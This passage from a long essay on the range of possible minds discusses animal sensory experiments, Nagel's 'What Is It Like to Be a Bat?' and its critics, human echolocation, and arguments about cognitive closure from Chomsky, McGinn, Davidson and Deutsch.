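Here a is the cylinder's radius, σ is its conductivity, and σ₀ is the conductivity of the water. If the cylinder conducts as well as the water, its imprimence is zero and it has no effect on the field. Glass conducts almost nothing, so a glass rod with a radius of 1 centimetre has an imprimence of about 1. A cylinder with twice the radius that conducts 60% as well as water has an imprimence of 4 × 0.4 / 1.6, which is also 1. In theory, a fish that relied on its electric sense alone could not tell the two apart if they were in the same place.

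The tests used identical porous pots, 15 centimetres long, with different contents. The zoologist R. McNeill Alexander, who shared a laboratory with Machin at the time, gives the results in *A New Sense for Muddy Water*. The fish could tell a pot of aquarium water from a pot in which a quarter of the water was distilled, making it less conductive. It could also detect a glass tube 2 millimetres wide inside a pot. But it could not tell a pot of diluted water from a pot of undiluted water containing a glass tube that produced the same electrical effect. This failure is especially good evidence of an electric sense, because smell or sight might help a fish tell pots apart but would not make it confuse precisely the ones that match electrically. Lissmann and Machin had only two fish. They ran most tests on one and repeated the crucial ones on the other.

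Researchers still use this kind of training. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Kayla Goforth, Kenneth Lohmann and colleagues tested the magnetic sense of young loggerhead turtles. They exposed each turtle to two artificial magnetic fields, which matched those of two places in the ocean, and fed it in only one. Captive turtles that expect food raise their heads, open their mouths and paddle, which the researchers call dancing. With no food present, the turtles danced more in the field where they had eaten. Familiarity could not explain the difference, because they had spent equal time in both fields.

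Goforth and colleagues also exposed turtles to weak radio-frequency fields, which disrupted the turtles' ability to hold a direction by magnetic compass but did not affect the dancing. The turtles therefore seem to have two magnetic senses that work in different ways, one for direction and one for place. Nobody has yet identified the receptor for either.

### A map with five dimensions

These experiments each show that an animal has a particular sense. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, propose comparing whole animals along five dimensions, each of which experimenters can investigate. They reject the question of whether one species is "more conscious" than another, because a single scale would hide how animals differ. An elephant, for example, probably has richer experiences of smell than a person and less detailed experiences of sight.

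| Dimension | What varies | An example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How finely the animal consciously perceives things, judged separately for each sense | Can it learn to respond to very slight differences? |
| Evaluative richness | How finely it experiences things as good or bad | Does it weigh one need against another? |
| Unity | How far its experiences at one time belong to a single perspective | If it learns a task with one eye, can it do the task with the other? |
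| Temporality | How far its experiences join up over time | Can it plan for a future need? |
| Selfhood | How far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world | Does it notice, in a mirror, a mark on its own body? |

Rats will enter a colder chamber for a sweeter drink, which suggests that they weigh taste and temperature on a common scale. Pigeons can transfer what they learn with one eye to the other if they saw it in the lower front part of their view, but almost none can if they saw it in the upper or side parts. Birds lack the thick bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of a mammal's brain, and Birch and colleagues raise the possibility that a bird might contain two conscious subjects. In 2019 researchers reported that cleaner wrasse, a small fish, scraped their throats after seeing a coloured mark there in a mirror, though other scientists dispute what this shows.

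All five dimensions concern conscious experience, but animals might sense and respond to much of the world unconsciously. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, can respond to objects that they report not seeing. Birch and colleagues therefore look for tasks that people can do only when they are aware of what they are sensing. One is learning that a puff of air will hit the eye a second after a tone, which people apparently do only if they consciously notice both. An animal that learns such a connection shows some evidence of conscious perception, provided that this kind of learning also requires awareness in animals.

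A species' results on all five dimensions make up its "consciousness profile", which locates it in what Birch and colleagues call the "space of possible forms of experience". This is close to the idea of a space of possible minds, but with axes that experiments can inform. They published profiles for elephants, the crow family, and octopuses and their relatives, and described them as conjectures. They also say that the choice of axes is pragmatic. The richness of sight, for instance, combines how much an animal sees at once with how fine a difference it can detect. If animals often do well on one and poorly on the other, a single score for vision will mislead, and the axis will have to be split.

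Dung and Newen later doubled the scheme's dimensions from five to ten, as *All animals are conscious in their own way* (2024) recounts, and separated strong indicators of consciousness from weak ones that count only in combination. They aimed to determine which animals are conscious as well as how their experiences differ. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) proposes using the original five dimensions to study how people judge animal minds, which would give a map of opinions like the one Gray, Gray and Wegner made.

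Veit and colleagues applied the five dimensions to the crow family and found signs of some richness on all of them, most clearly on temporality. They could not assign scores, because nobody has worked out what a comparable score would be. Nicola Clayton co-wrote both papers, so the review is not an independent check on the framework. After five years, researchers had used the framework to organise a good deal of evidence, but they still could not use it to measure the distance between two species.

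### What observation leaves open

Experiments on animal senses show which differences an animal can detect and how it responds to them, but not what detecting them is like. Lissmann and Machin invented the word "imprimence" partly to avoid phrases such as "electrical visibility", which would suggest something about the fish's experience. Alexander calls the electric sense "utterly unlike anything that we humans can experience". People do lack the sense, but no experiment shows how it feels to the fish, so it might feel something like touch.

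Brain recordings come somewhat closer to showing whether an animal has experiences. Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a very faint light. A cue showed the crows which movement meant yes only after a delay, so they could not prepare the movement in advance. Neurons in one part of the brain responded in two stages. Veit and colleagues, who describe the experiment, link the first burst to unconscious detection of the light and the second to conscious perception of it, as in monkeys. This is good evidence that crows' brains separate registering a light from being ready to report it. Someone who doubts that crows have experiences can still say that the second burst marks a decision that a light was there, without any experience of the light.

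A failed test can also mislead. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) notes that the standard laboratory tasks work well for mammals and birds but give mixed or limited results for reptiles, fish and insects. These tasks need long training and may have little to do with how an animal normally lives. A fish that fails one may lack the ability, or may have no reason to use it there.

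All the animals in these studies also come from one planet and share ancestors, so they cannot show how much further minds could vary, or whether every mind must have a feature that every known animal has. Rats, iguanas and hermit crabs, for example, all trade one need off against another. Perhaps any mind would have to, or perhaps these three do it because they all descend from animals that could starve.

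## Arguments from experience: whether we can know what it is like to be a bat

Thomas Nagel based his argument on the difference between what experiments show about a bat's sonar and how the echoes seem to the bat. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) argues that bats have experiences that people cannot imagine, and that a purely physical description of a bat would leave them out. He used the bat only as an example, to argue against philosophers who hoped to identify the mind with the workings of the brain, as chemists had identified water with H₂O. In an anniversary edition of the essay, Nagel (2024) recalls that bats nested in the woodwork of his country house in Pennsylvania, and that one occasionally got lost indoors.

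### "Something it is like"

Nagel starts by defining an organism as having conscious experience if there is "something it is like to be that organism", meaning something it is like for the organism itself. Presumably there is nothing it is like to be a brick. Nagel warns that the wording can mislead, because people who ask what something is like often want a comparison, while he is asking how things are for the subject. He calls this the subjective character of experience.

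Nagel thought the theories of his day left out what an experience is like for the one having it. A theory might, for example, define pain as the state that injury causes and that makes an animal pull away. Nagel objected that a robot could meet such a definition and feel nothing. He granted that perhaps any robot complex enough to behave like a person would have experiences, but he thought nobody could discover this just by analysing the concept of experience.

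### From bats to facts beyond human language

Nagel assumes that bats have experiences, because they are mammals. He chooses bats over wasps or flounders because many people doubt that those animals experience anything. He also assumes that sonar works unlike any human sense, so there is no reason to suppose that it feels like anything people can experience or imagine.

Imagining a bat's life does not tell Nagel what it is like for a bat to be a bat. He pictures having webbed arms, seeing badly, catching insects in his mouth at dusk and spending the day upside down in an attic, but this tells him only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat. Imagination draws its materials from a person's own experience, and he doubts that adding to them, removing some or modifying them would give the right result. Someone who tries to imagine sonar will probably imagine seeing a dim, grainy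 picture of a cave instead. Even if a person could gradually turn into a bat, nothing in their present make-up would let them imagine the later stages.

People can form a rough idea of a bat's experience from its body and behaviour. They can reasonably conclude that it feels some kind of pain, fear and hunger, and that its sonar gives it a three-dimensional sense of what lies ahead. Nagel thinks each of these experiences also has a specific character that people cannot conceive.

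Nagel uses "point of view" to mean a type that many individuals can share, so he is not claiming that experience is private. One person can understand another's toothache because the two are alike. Understanding becomes harder the more two creatures differ, and it can fail even between people. Nagel says, for example, that he has no access to the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth.

Physical science advances by moving away from particular points of view. A Martian without eyesight could understand lightning as an electrical discharge without ever knowing how a flash looks to people, because lightning is more than its appearance. Nagel doubts that experience can be separated from its appearance in this way, since he cannot see what would be left of a bat's experience without the bat's viewpoint. If he is right, a more objective description takes us further from the experience.

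Nagel argues that experience can have a specific character that we cannot conceive, though some philosophers would say it makes no sense to claim that a fact exists if nobody can conceive of it. He imagines intelligent bats or Martians who study humans and cannot conceive what human experience is like. They might conclude that only general terms such as "perception" and "appetite" apply to us. We know that they would be wrong, because we know how specific our own experience is, and we would make the same mistake if we denied that theirs is specific too.

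Nagel concludes that there are facts that no human language can express. He distinguishes them from facts that people have not discovered yet. For example, the infinite numbers that the mathematician Georg Cantor discovered would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before then, but humans were capable of understanding them. Humans might never be able to understand some facts, however long humanity lasted. Nagel later defended this claim against the philosopher Donald Davidson.

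The reversed case shows that a mind's failure to conceive of something is poor evidence that the thing doesn't exist, but it doesn't show that the Martians must fail. Someone could agree that human experience is highly specific and still hold that a thorough enough Martian would discover every detail of it.

Nagel allows that the mind may be physical. He imagines someone who locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. That person has reason to believe the caterpillar became the butterfly, without any idea how. Nagel thinks people may be in the same position with brains and experiences. In 2024 he wrote that he suspects the two are aspects of a single thing for which nobody yet has a concept.

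### People who echolocate

In a footnote, Nagel qualifies the premise that people have no sense like sonar. Some blind people detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane and listening to the echoes.

Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, tested eight blind people who had echolocated with mouth clicks every day for more than three years. The participants could detect a 3-centimetre change in the distance of a disk about 50 centimetres away, and a 7-centimetre change at 150 centimetres. They did equally well with disks 28.5 and 80 centimetres across. When the echo was weaker, because the disk was smaller or further away, they clicked louder and more often, and bats also adjust their cries as they hunt.

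Brain scans suggest that expert human echolocators process echoes differently from other sounds. Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011), in *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation*, played two experts recordings of their own clicks, with and without the echoes. One had become blind early in life and the other late. In both, the echoes produced extra activity in the calcarine cortex, an area that handles vision in sighted people, but not in the auditory cortex. *Retinotopic-like maps of spatial sound in primary 'visual' cortex* compared five experts with at least 20 years of daily practice, five blind people who did not echolocate, and five sighted people. In the experts, sounds from different places activated the visual cortex in an orderly map, much as light does in sighted people.

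We can't safely conclude that echolocation feels like seeing, because a brain area may do a different job in someone who has never seen. Echolocation also differs from sight, which is sharpest straight ahead. In the study *Human Echolocators Have Better Localization Off Axis*, nine blind people located objects better off to one side. The samples in all these studies are small because few people use echolocation regularly. A 2026 study, *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation*, compared only four experts with 21 sighted people.

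Nagel allows that someone who knew what human echolocation was like might use that experience to imagine a bat's finer sonar. The resulting idea would be rough, because the person would have taken up the bat's point of view only roughly. Expert human echolocators therefore count against the simple version of his conclusion, that people can have no idea what sonar is like because bats are a different species. They don't count against his main premise, since they owe their better idea of sonar to having an experience of that general kind. They also have human ears and brains, and nobody can check how close their experience comes to a bat's.

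Having an experience does not guarantee understanding it. Many blind people once believed that they felt nearby obstacles on the skin of the face, an ability called "facial vision". In the 1940s psychologists at Cornell University asked blind people and blindfolded sighted people to walk towards a wall and stop before they hit it. They could still do this with their faces covered, but they walked into the wall when their ears were blocked. The blind people who thought they felt obstacles on their skin had been relying on echoes for years.

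### Whether the bat has a point of view

In *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993), the philosopher Kathleen Akins used research on the bat's brain to argue that a bat may have no point of view, so there may be nothing for people to miss. Sean Allen-Hermanson reconstructs and criticises her argument in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*.

Akins imagines a tiny pilot, the "wingflapper", who sits inside the bat's head and flies it by watching a panel of dials. The dials show the direction and distance of an insect, the bat's own speed, and whether the insect is worth eating. Each dial stands for a region of the bat's auditory cortex that processes that information. Akins argues that the pilot has so little to do that a few simple rules could replace it, such as turning sharply upwards whenever something large looms ahead.

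Akins adds that the bat seems to keep very little information. It hunts in three phases (searching, approaching and closing in) and apparently discards whatever the next phase does not require. By the end it knows the insect's distance precisely and probably not much else. She infers that the bat is unlikely to combine its echoes into a picture of a world of lasting objects. If it has no such picture, she sees little sense in saying it has a point of view. She presents this as a reasonable reading of the evidence rather than a proof.

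The evidence about bats suggests otherwise. Allen-Hermanson observes that many neurons in human sensory areas also respond to one narrow feature, and the brain combines their signals later. If a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat keeps closing in or goes back to approaching instead of starting a new search, so it seems to remember the moth. Bats can also tell needle-leaved trees from broad-leaved ones by their echoes. They use their eyes too, and partly deafened little brown bats have avoided strings 2 millimetres thick in dim light. Bats looked almost blind in some earlier tests, perhaps because ordinary room lighting dazzled them.

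Akins's argument also depends on the theory that experience requires a unified picture of objects. A sneeze is a reflex and involves no such picture, but people feel themselves sneeze. Even if she were right about bats, Nagel could choose another animal. His reversed case needs only humans, and nobody in the debate has to infer human experience from brain recordings.

### Whether enough detail would settle it

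The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that researchers could find out everything worth knowing about a bat's experience. He illustrated this with a game in which one player describes an animal's experience and the other tries to catch a mistake. If the first player says that a deer is admiring an orange sunset, the second can reply that deer do not distinguish orange. If the first says that a bat recognised an eagle by sonar, the second can ask how far away the eagle was, because sonar works only at short range. Sometimes the answer requires a new experiment, for instance on whether a bat can tell spread feathers from folded ones. Dennett would provisionally accept any description that survives every challenge, and he pointed out that people treat one another's accounts of experience the same way.

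Facts about bats' bodies can correct many bad guesses about their experience. For example, a muscle closes off a bat's hearing in time with each squeak, which counts against the guess that bats find their own loud squeaks painful.

Nagel could accept all these findings and say that they concern only what the bat detects and does. Dennett denied that there is anything more. He coined "zagnet" for an object that is physically identical to a magnet but is not really a magnet. Nobody thinks such an object is possible, and Dennett thought it equally senseless to suppose that a creature could be physically identical to a conscious person but lack consciousness. Nagel replies that no description of a body, however complete, logically guarantees an inner life. But he suspects that body and inner life are necessarily connected in a way that present concepts conceal, so he does not think that unconscious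 duplicates of people could really exist.

New facts about bats seem unlikely to decide between them, since each can fit any discovery into his own account. In *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?*, Peter Hacker rejects the terms of the debate. He argues that once someone has said what an experience was and how they felt in having it, no further "quality" remains to explain. That may remove the puzzle for people, who can say how they felt, but it doesn't obviously help with bats.

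### Whether people lack a fact or a skill

Another reply accepts that people lack something that bats have, but denies that what they lack is a fact. In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) argues that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. Laurence Nemirow had defended a similar view in a 1979 dissertation.

David Lewis compared people to a simple machine that recognises patterns by matching them against stored templates. The machine makes a template only when it meets a pattern. Given a complete description of a pattern it has never met, it has all the information but still cannot recognise the pattern. On this view, a scientist who knew everything about a bat's brain would be in the same position. Nagel's Martians could likewise know every fact about human beings and lack only the ability to imagine being one.

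One problem for Lewis's account is that people seem to know what some experiences are like without being able to remember, imagine or recognise them. Someone who looks at a single shade on a chart of 300 reds knows how it looks, but a minute later may be unable to picture it exactly or pick it out from its neighbours. Lewis's defenders could say that the person has the ability while looking at the chart, but an ability that vanishes when one looks away is much weaker than the abilities Lewis describes.

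It is also unclear how much Lewis meant to deny. Schwarz says in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* that nearly everyone takes Lewis's view to rule out any knowledge of facts, and traces this to a misunderstanding of what Lewis meant by "information". If Schwarz is right, Lewis and Nagel disagree less than they seem to. In either case, a person still cannot imagine the bat's experience. The conclusion at risk is Nagel's claim that some facts lie beyond human language.

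### Describing experience from outside

Nagel ended his paper by proposing an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences, at least in part, to creatures that could never have them. He suggested starting with people, by trying to explain sight to someone blind from birth. He dismissed comparisons such as "Red is like the sound of a trumpet" and thought the structure of perception would be easier to convey. Tümkaya, in *A Novel Reading of Thomas Nagel's "Challenge" to Physicalism*, takes this project as a sign that Nagel wanted a scientific account of experience all along. Nagel agrees that people misread him when they say he put consciousness beyond science, though he thinks the science will need more than physical concepts.

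Andrew Lee develops the idea in *Objective Phenomenology*, arguing that facts purely about how experiences are structured are objective, meaning that someone can understand them without having had the experiences. For example, orange is more like red than like blue, and the hues form a circle from red through yellow, green and blue and back to red. A person blind from birth can learn all of this.

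The same illustration shows what a structural description may leave out. Suppose that someone's hues were all shifted a third of the way round the circle, so that ripe tomatoes looked to them as grass looks to other people. Orange would still seem closer to red than to blue, and every other comparison between hues would come out the same. A description of the structure would therefore fit this person and other people equally well. Real colours are less symmetrical. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so an actual shift might be detectable.

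An objective phenomenology of animals could use experiments that biologists already do. Lissmann and Machin's electric fish could not tell apart two pots that distorted its electric field equally. If the fish has electric experiences, the two pots presumably feel the same to it, and a person can understand that without an electric sense. A sighted person can likewise understand that human echolocators locate things best off to one side. But these experiments show which differences an animal can detect, and those differences reveal the structure of its experience only if it is conscious of them. The method would therefore also need tests like those Birch and colleagues proposed for separating conscious from unconscious perception.

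Some philosophers want to describe more than the structure of experience. *Toward an objective phenomenological vocabulary* (2013) takes up the comparison of scarlet to a trumpet blast, which Nagel dismissed. It draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce for terms that would apply equally to both, and separates the intensity of a quality from the vividness of the experience. Akins (1993), in *A bat without qualities?*, questions the assumption that science will reveal the shape of an experience but leave out its "tone or shading". She argues that nobody can tell in advance what science will reveal. Her argument is a good reason for caution about Nagel's expectation of eventually hitting a "blank wall", but it gives no reason to think he was wrong.

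### What a limit on imagination says about other minds

Early in his paper, Nagel writes that experience no doubt occurs in "countless forms totally unimaginable to us" on other planets. Nothing else in the paper supports this claim. His reasoning about bats would work equally well in a universe whose only minds were those of humans and bats. A universe could also contain countless kinds of mind whose senses were all close enough to ours for people to imagine their experience. If understanding a mind means being able to imagine its experience, the argument supports the claim that some minds are beyond human understanding, but it does not show that human minds are a tiny part of the range of minds.

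Nagel's argument suggests a way to judge how near two minds are, by how well one can take up the other's point of view. Nagel describes the distances between people and between species as a continuum. By this test, human minds are further apart than Bostrom's comparison of two brains implies, because Nagel says he cannot know what experience is like for a person deaf and blind from birth. But the test does not give a distance in the ordinary sense, because the result can differ depending on who is imagining whom. Someone who went blind at 14 can imagine the visual experience of a sighted friend, while someone blind from birth cannot, yet the sighted friend may be equally good or bad at imagining the lives of both. The test also cannot place minds that people cannot imagine at all, so it cannot show whether two such minds are alike or how many there are.

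## Arguments from human limits: thoughts no human could think

Nagel's argument about bats concerns experiences that people cannot imagine. Other philosophers have argued that there are also truths, perhaps including ordinary scientific ones, that no human could ever think, however long science lasts.

The argument usually begins with biology. The human brain evolved to help our ancestors survive and have children. Every other animal's brain limits what it can understand. No armadillo can do arithmetic, and presumably no monkey can form the concept of an electron. It would be strange luck if evolution had given one species of ape a brain that could grasp everything. So some truths are probably beyond us, and a mind with a different structure might grasp them.

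This reasoning has two gaps. The lack of a guarantee that we can understand everything does not show that there are things we cannot understand. And even if there are such things, perhaps no other mind could understand them either. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) adds that exactly how our genes constrain scientific theories remains unclear, and that people who skip this question often conclude too quickly that we cannot understand parts of the world.

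In an 1881 letter quoted by Vlerick and Boudry (2017) in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Charles Darwin wondered whether the convictions of a mind descended from lower animals deserve any trust, since nobody would trust a monkey's. His doubt was about whether our beliefs are reliable, a related but different question from how far our thinking can reach. The doubt also undermines itself if taken too far, because it relies on the theory of evolution, which is one of those convictions.

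### Problems, mysteries and bounded minds

The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Reflections on Language* (1975), divided open questions into "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, and "mysteries", which will always elude them. He reasoned that children can master the grammar of a language in a few years, from patchy evidence, only because inborn structure rules out most of the grammars that would fit what they hear. The same structure must make some other conceivable languages very hard to learn. Chomsky expected that in science, too, whatever helps people find good theories in some areas will steer them away from good theories in others. He suggested that the causes of human behaviour might be a mystery of this kind.

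The comparison with language also supports the opposite conclusion, that a limit on what comes naturally to people need not limit what they can work out. A child might never pick up a language in which people ask questions by saying the whole sentence backwards, but an adult could still work out each question with a pencil, slowly and without any feel for it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the term "epistemic boundedness" in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A mind is epistemically bounded if its make-up puts some truths beyond it. Fodor held that abilities such as vision belong to specialised systems, or modules, which work fast and ignore most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. A mind built entirely of modules would obviously have limits, but Fodor thought an all-purpose intelligence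 would have them too. Any mind needs some structure to learn at all, such as a stock of basic concepts or a preference for trying some hypotheses before others, and he could not see how a mind with such a structure could have every truth within its reach.

That conclusion seems hasty. The ten digits and the rules for combining them are a fixed structure, yet they can express every whole number, however large. They can't express everything, since nobody can write the square root of 2 in full as a decimal. So if we know only that a mind has a structure, we can infer very little about which truths it will miss, or whether it will miss any that matter.

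### McGinn's argument that the mind-body problem is closed to us

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the British philosopher Colin McGinn tried to identify an actual mystery. He defined "cognitive closure" by saying that a type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to a grasp of it. Closure depends on the kind of mind, so a monkey may be able to grasp what a rat cannot. It has no bearing on what is real, since electrons exist whether or not monkeys can think about them.

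McGinn illustrates closure with what he calls a Humean mind, after David Hume, who held that every idea copies some earlier impression. A creature with such a mind could notice that heating a sealed jar of gas raises the pressure. It could never form the idea of a molecule, because it has never perceived one, so it could never learn why. It might still sense that something needed explaining, and stay puzzled for ever. McGinn believes that humans are in this position when they ask how a brain produces consciousness. He argues for this in steps:

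1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how brains produce consciousness. The alternatives are a miracle or a brute fact with no explanation, and he rejects both.
2. Introspection cannot reveal P. People who look inward find their experiences, but not the way those experiences depend on the brain.
3. Observing the brain cannot reveal P either. The senses present things as laid out in space, and no spatial arrangement that we can imagine seeing in a brain would make it clear why the brain is conscious.
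4. Nor can we infer P from what we observe. Scientists form concepts of unseen things by extending what they see, as when they thought of molecules as very small objects. Explaining physical events in the brain takes only more concepts of that sort, which no more include P than they include consciousness.
5. No other route is open to us, so humans can never grasp P.

McGinn's argument depends most on its fourth step, which also looks like the weakest. Physicists arrived at the electromagnetic field from experiments, though it is not a small version of anything visible. In McGinn's more cautious version of the step, scientists introduce only the concepts they need to explain their data, and they never need P to explain data about the brain. But researchers can record a person's brain and also ask what she is seeing, and explaining the two kinds of data together does require something that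 connects them. McGinn could answer that such data yield only correlations, whereas he wants an explanation that makes the connection intelligible. Perhaps no theory will ever provide one, but his argument was supposed to establish that none will, and here it seems to rely on our present inability to imagine such a theory.

McGinn also distinguishes relative closure, where only some minds can solve a problem, from absolute closure, where no possible mind can. Only relative closure supports the idea that other minds could think what we can't. McGinn can "just about" make sense of a mind that could solve the mind-body problem. It would form all its concepts, including those of brains and experiences, the way people form concepts of numbers, without relying on the senses or introspection. He suggests that we might think of God's mind like this. But he also says he would not be surprised if the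 problem were insoluble for every mind, in which case his best example of a human limit would not be specific to humans.

On McGinn's account, our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and still fail to understand consciousness if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection, as we do. Fodor, reviewing McGinn in the London Review of Books (*Too hard for our kind of mind*), sums up the claim as being that we are either not smart enough or "smart in the wrong way", and adds that these may come to the same thing. But they have different implications for how possible minds are arranged. If we are only not smart enough, minds could be ranked on a ladder like Aquinas's, with ours some way up. If we are smart in the wrong way, a mind worse than ours at almost everything could still understand consciousness.

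### Whether we could recognise a mind that we could not interpret

The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could have a reason to believe in thoughts wholly unlike our own. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) criticizes the idea that different peoples or eras see the world through different systems of concepts. Davidson proposed that two speakers have different systems only if their languages resist translation. But if we could translate nothing a creature produced, it is hard to see what evidence we would have that it was speaking and not just making noises.

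Davidson thought this short argument reached the right answer but needed support, some of which comes from how interpretation works. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands.) If she has good eyesight and a clear view, she probably sees the boat correctly and uses the word "yawl" for ketches. To work out what she means, you have to assume that most of what she believes is true. You have to do the same with a stranger whose language you have never heard, but you must assume much more. Davidson called this assumption charity and held that interpreters have no choice about it. Anyone we succeed in interpreting will therefore turn out to agree with us about most things.

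Davidson also argued from the concept of truth. He held that an alien system of concepts would have to be largely true and yet untranslatable. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski had shown that an adequate theory of truth for a language must yield, for every sentence, a statement of when that sentence is true. In English, the statement for the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is that it is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of it. Davidson concluded that we cannot understand truth in a language apart from translation into one we know.

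Davidson questions whether we could identify a language we can't translate by going through one we can. Perhaps we could translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, while Saturnians could translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, and Plutonian made no sense to us, we would start to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian.

His argument applies directly to the idea of a space of minds. Different points of view, he writes, make sense only if there is "a common coordinate system on which to plot them", and a wholly alien mind is supposed to share no such system with us. A map can still include minds that differ in memory, senses or planning, because people can describe all those differences. The argument is a problem for anyone who places minds on the map and then adds that nothing we could ever think would apply to them.

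Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), and Terence Rajivan Edward reconstructs the reply in *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009). Nagel imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine. They cannot acquire the concepts needed to understand many truths that other adults understand. Yet they have general ideas such as existence and truth, so one of them could say, correctly, that there may be things none of them will ever understand. Nagel then imagines beings who are to us as we are to these people. If they would be wrong to treat the limits of their thought as the limits of what exists, so would we.

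Edward objects that this only explains why Nagel's view is intuitive. Davidson departed from the intuitive view because of his argument from Tarski, which Nagel never discusses. Edward then offers a different way to allow for truths we can't understand. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign, and the others explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child knows what a king, a move and checkmate are but can't follow the explanation, and tests show that the child never will. So a truth can be expressible in someone's language and still be too hard for that person to understand. Davidson could therefore accept that superior beings know truths we could never grasp, as long as those truths could in principle be translated into English.

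Davidson's argument also has a gap that helps Nagel's case. In a passing remark, Davidson set aside the possibility that translation might work in only one direction. Adults can translate everything the nine-year-olds say, but the nine-year-olds can translate only part of what adults say. The part they can translate is excellent evidence that the rest is speech too. Davidson himself allows that local failures of translation make sense against a background of success. So his argument has force against the idea of minds that have nothing in common with ours, but very little against the idea of minds that share a good deal with ours and go further.

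Davidson's argument also applies only to creatures that speak. An electric fish has no language to translate, yet Lissmann and Machin had good evidence that theirs could tell one pot from another. If visitors arrived in a spaceship and we could make nothing of their signals, the ship would still be strong evidence that somebody had planned the journey. Davidson could rightly object that we would not know their beliefs in any detail, but we would have enough reason to call them minds.

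### Having a theory and making sense of it

Vlerick and Boudry accept that a true theory might baffle everyone, and think that McGinn draws the wrong conclusion from this. They distinguish two failures that the word "understand" runs together. People are *representationally* closed to something if they can never produce the true theory of it. They are *psychologically* closed to a theory if they can never make intuitive sense of it, even with the theory in front of them. This gives four possible situations:

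| | A theory makes sense to people | The true theory never makes sense to people |
|---|---|---|
| **People can reach the true theory** | They have it and grasp it | They have it and can use it, but it baffles them |
| **People cannot reach the true theory** | They grasp a false theory instead | It would baffle them even if someone handed it over |

Vlerick and Boudry give quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in two places at once, as an example of a theory that people can use but perhaps never grasp. Physicists use Schrödinger's equation to predict the behaviour of particles very accurately, whether or not anyone can picture what the equation describes. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn shows only that a solution to the mind-body problem would baffle us, but treats this as proof that we could never find one.

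The charge fits part of McGinn's 1989 argument. The third step tests intuition by asking readers to try to conceive of something visible in the brain that would remove their sense of mystery. The fourth step is about how scientists come by new concepts, so it needs a separate answer. Vlerick and Boudry also draw too sharp a line between having a theory and grasping it. A physics textbook in a monkey's cage does not give the monkey access to physics. Somebody has to understand the equations well enough to use them, even if nobody can picture what they describe.

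They don't claim to have shown that every part of the world is open to us. In a later paper, *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) put more weight on the tools people use to extend their minds. Instruments detect ultraviolet light and X-rays, which our senses miss, and writing, mathematics and computers extend our memory and reasoning. These tools can be combined in endless ways, so *The end of science?* challenges anyone who believes in mysteries to show that no possible combination would bring us closer to a solution.

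Nobody could meet that demand, because nobody can survey every tool people might invent. But the optimist can't show that some combination of tools would work, either. McGinn (1993) concedes in *Problems in Philosophy* that his hypothesis can't be proved in the ordinary way, and he asks readers only for "mere respect". Arguing over who bears the burden of proof seems unlikely to move either side.

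### What a person with pencil and paper could do

Claims of cognitive closure are about what is possible in principle, so Vlerick and Boudry exclude truths that people will miss for lack of time, interest or money. They also exclude truths that are out of reach for reasons unrelated to our minds. For example, nobody on Earth can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, and a cleverer creature living here couldn't either.

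The physicist David Deutsch thinks that, apart from such cases, there are no thoughts humans could not think. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", by analogy with computers. Early calculating machines each did one kind of job, but a machine that can follow any list of instructions can do whatever any other computer does, given enough memory and time. Deutsch holds that the ability to explain is all-or-nothing in the same way and that humans have it. In his view, if another being understands more than we do because it thinks faster or remembers more, computers can make up the difference. He regards the claim that a being could understand things we could never understand, even with such help, as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

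Suppose a program takes a question about chemistry, carries out a trillion small steps, such as adding two numbers, and prints an answer that no chemist would have thought of. A person with a pencil could in principle carry out the same steps without knowing any chemistry. She would copy the program's stored numbers onto paper, then read each instruction, do the arithmetic, and write the result in the specified place. At ten seconds a step, without sleep, she would finish in about 317,000 years. If she slipped once in every million steps, she would make a million mistakes.

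Only practical limits stop the clerk from finishing the calculation. With a longer life, more paper and a habit of checking her work, she could do it. A billion people who could divide the work perfectly would take under three hours. Most computer scientists accept that a clerk like this, given unlimited time and paper, could carry out any step-by-step procedure. If so, no program can produce an answer that a human could not, in principle, also produce. Yampolskiy's pigeonhole argument does not apply to her, because it is based only on the number of states a brain can be in, and she can also store information on paper. She could not reproduce the thinking of Aquinas's angels, since they see every consequence of a truth without taking any steps.

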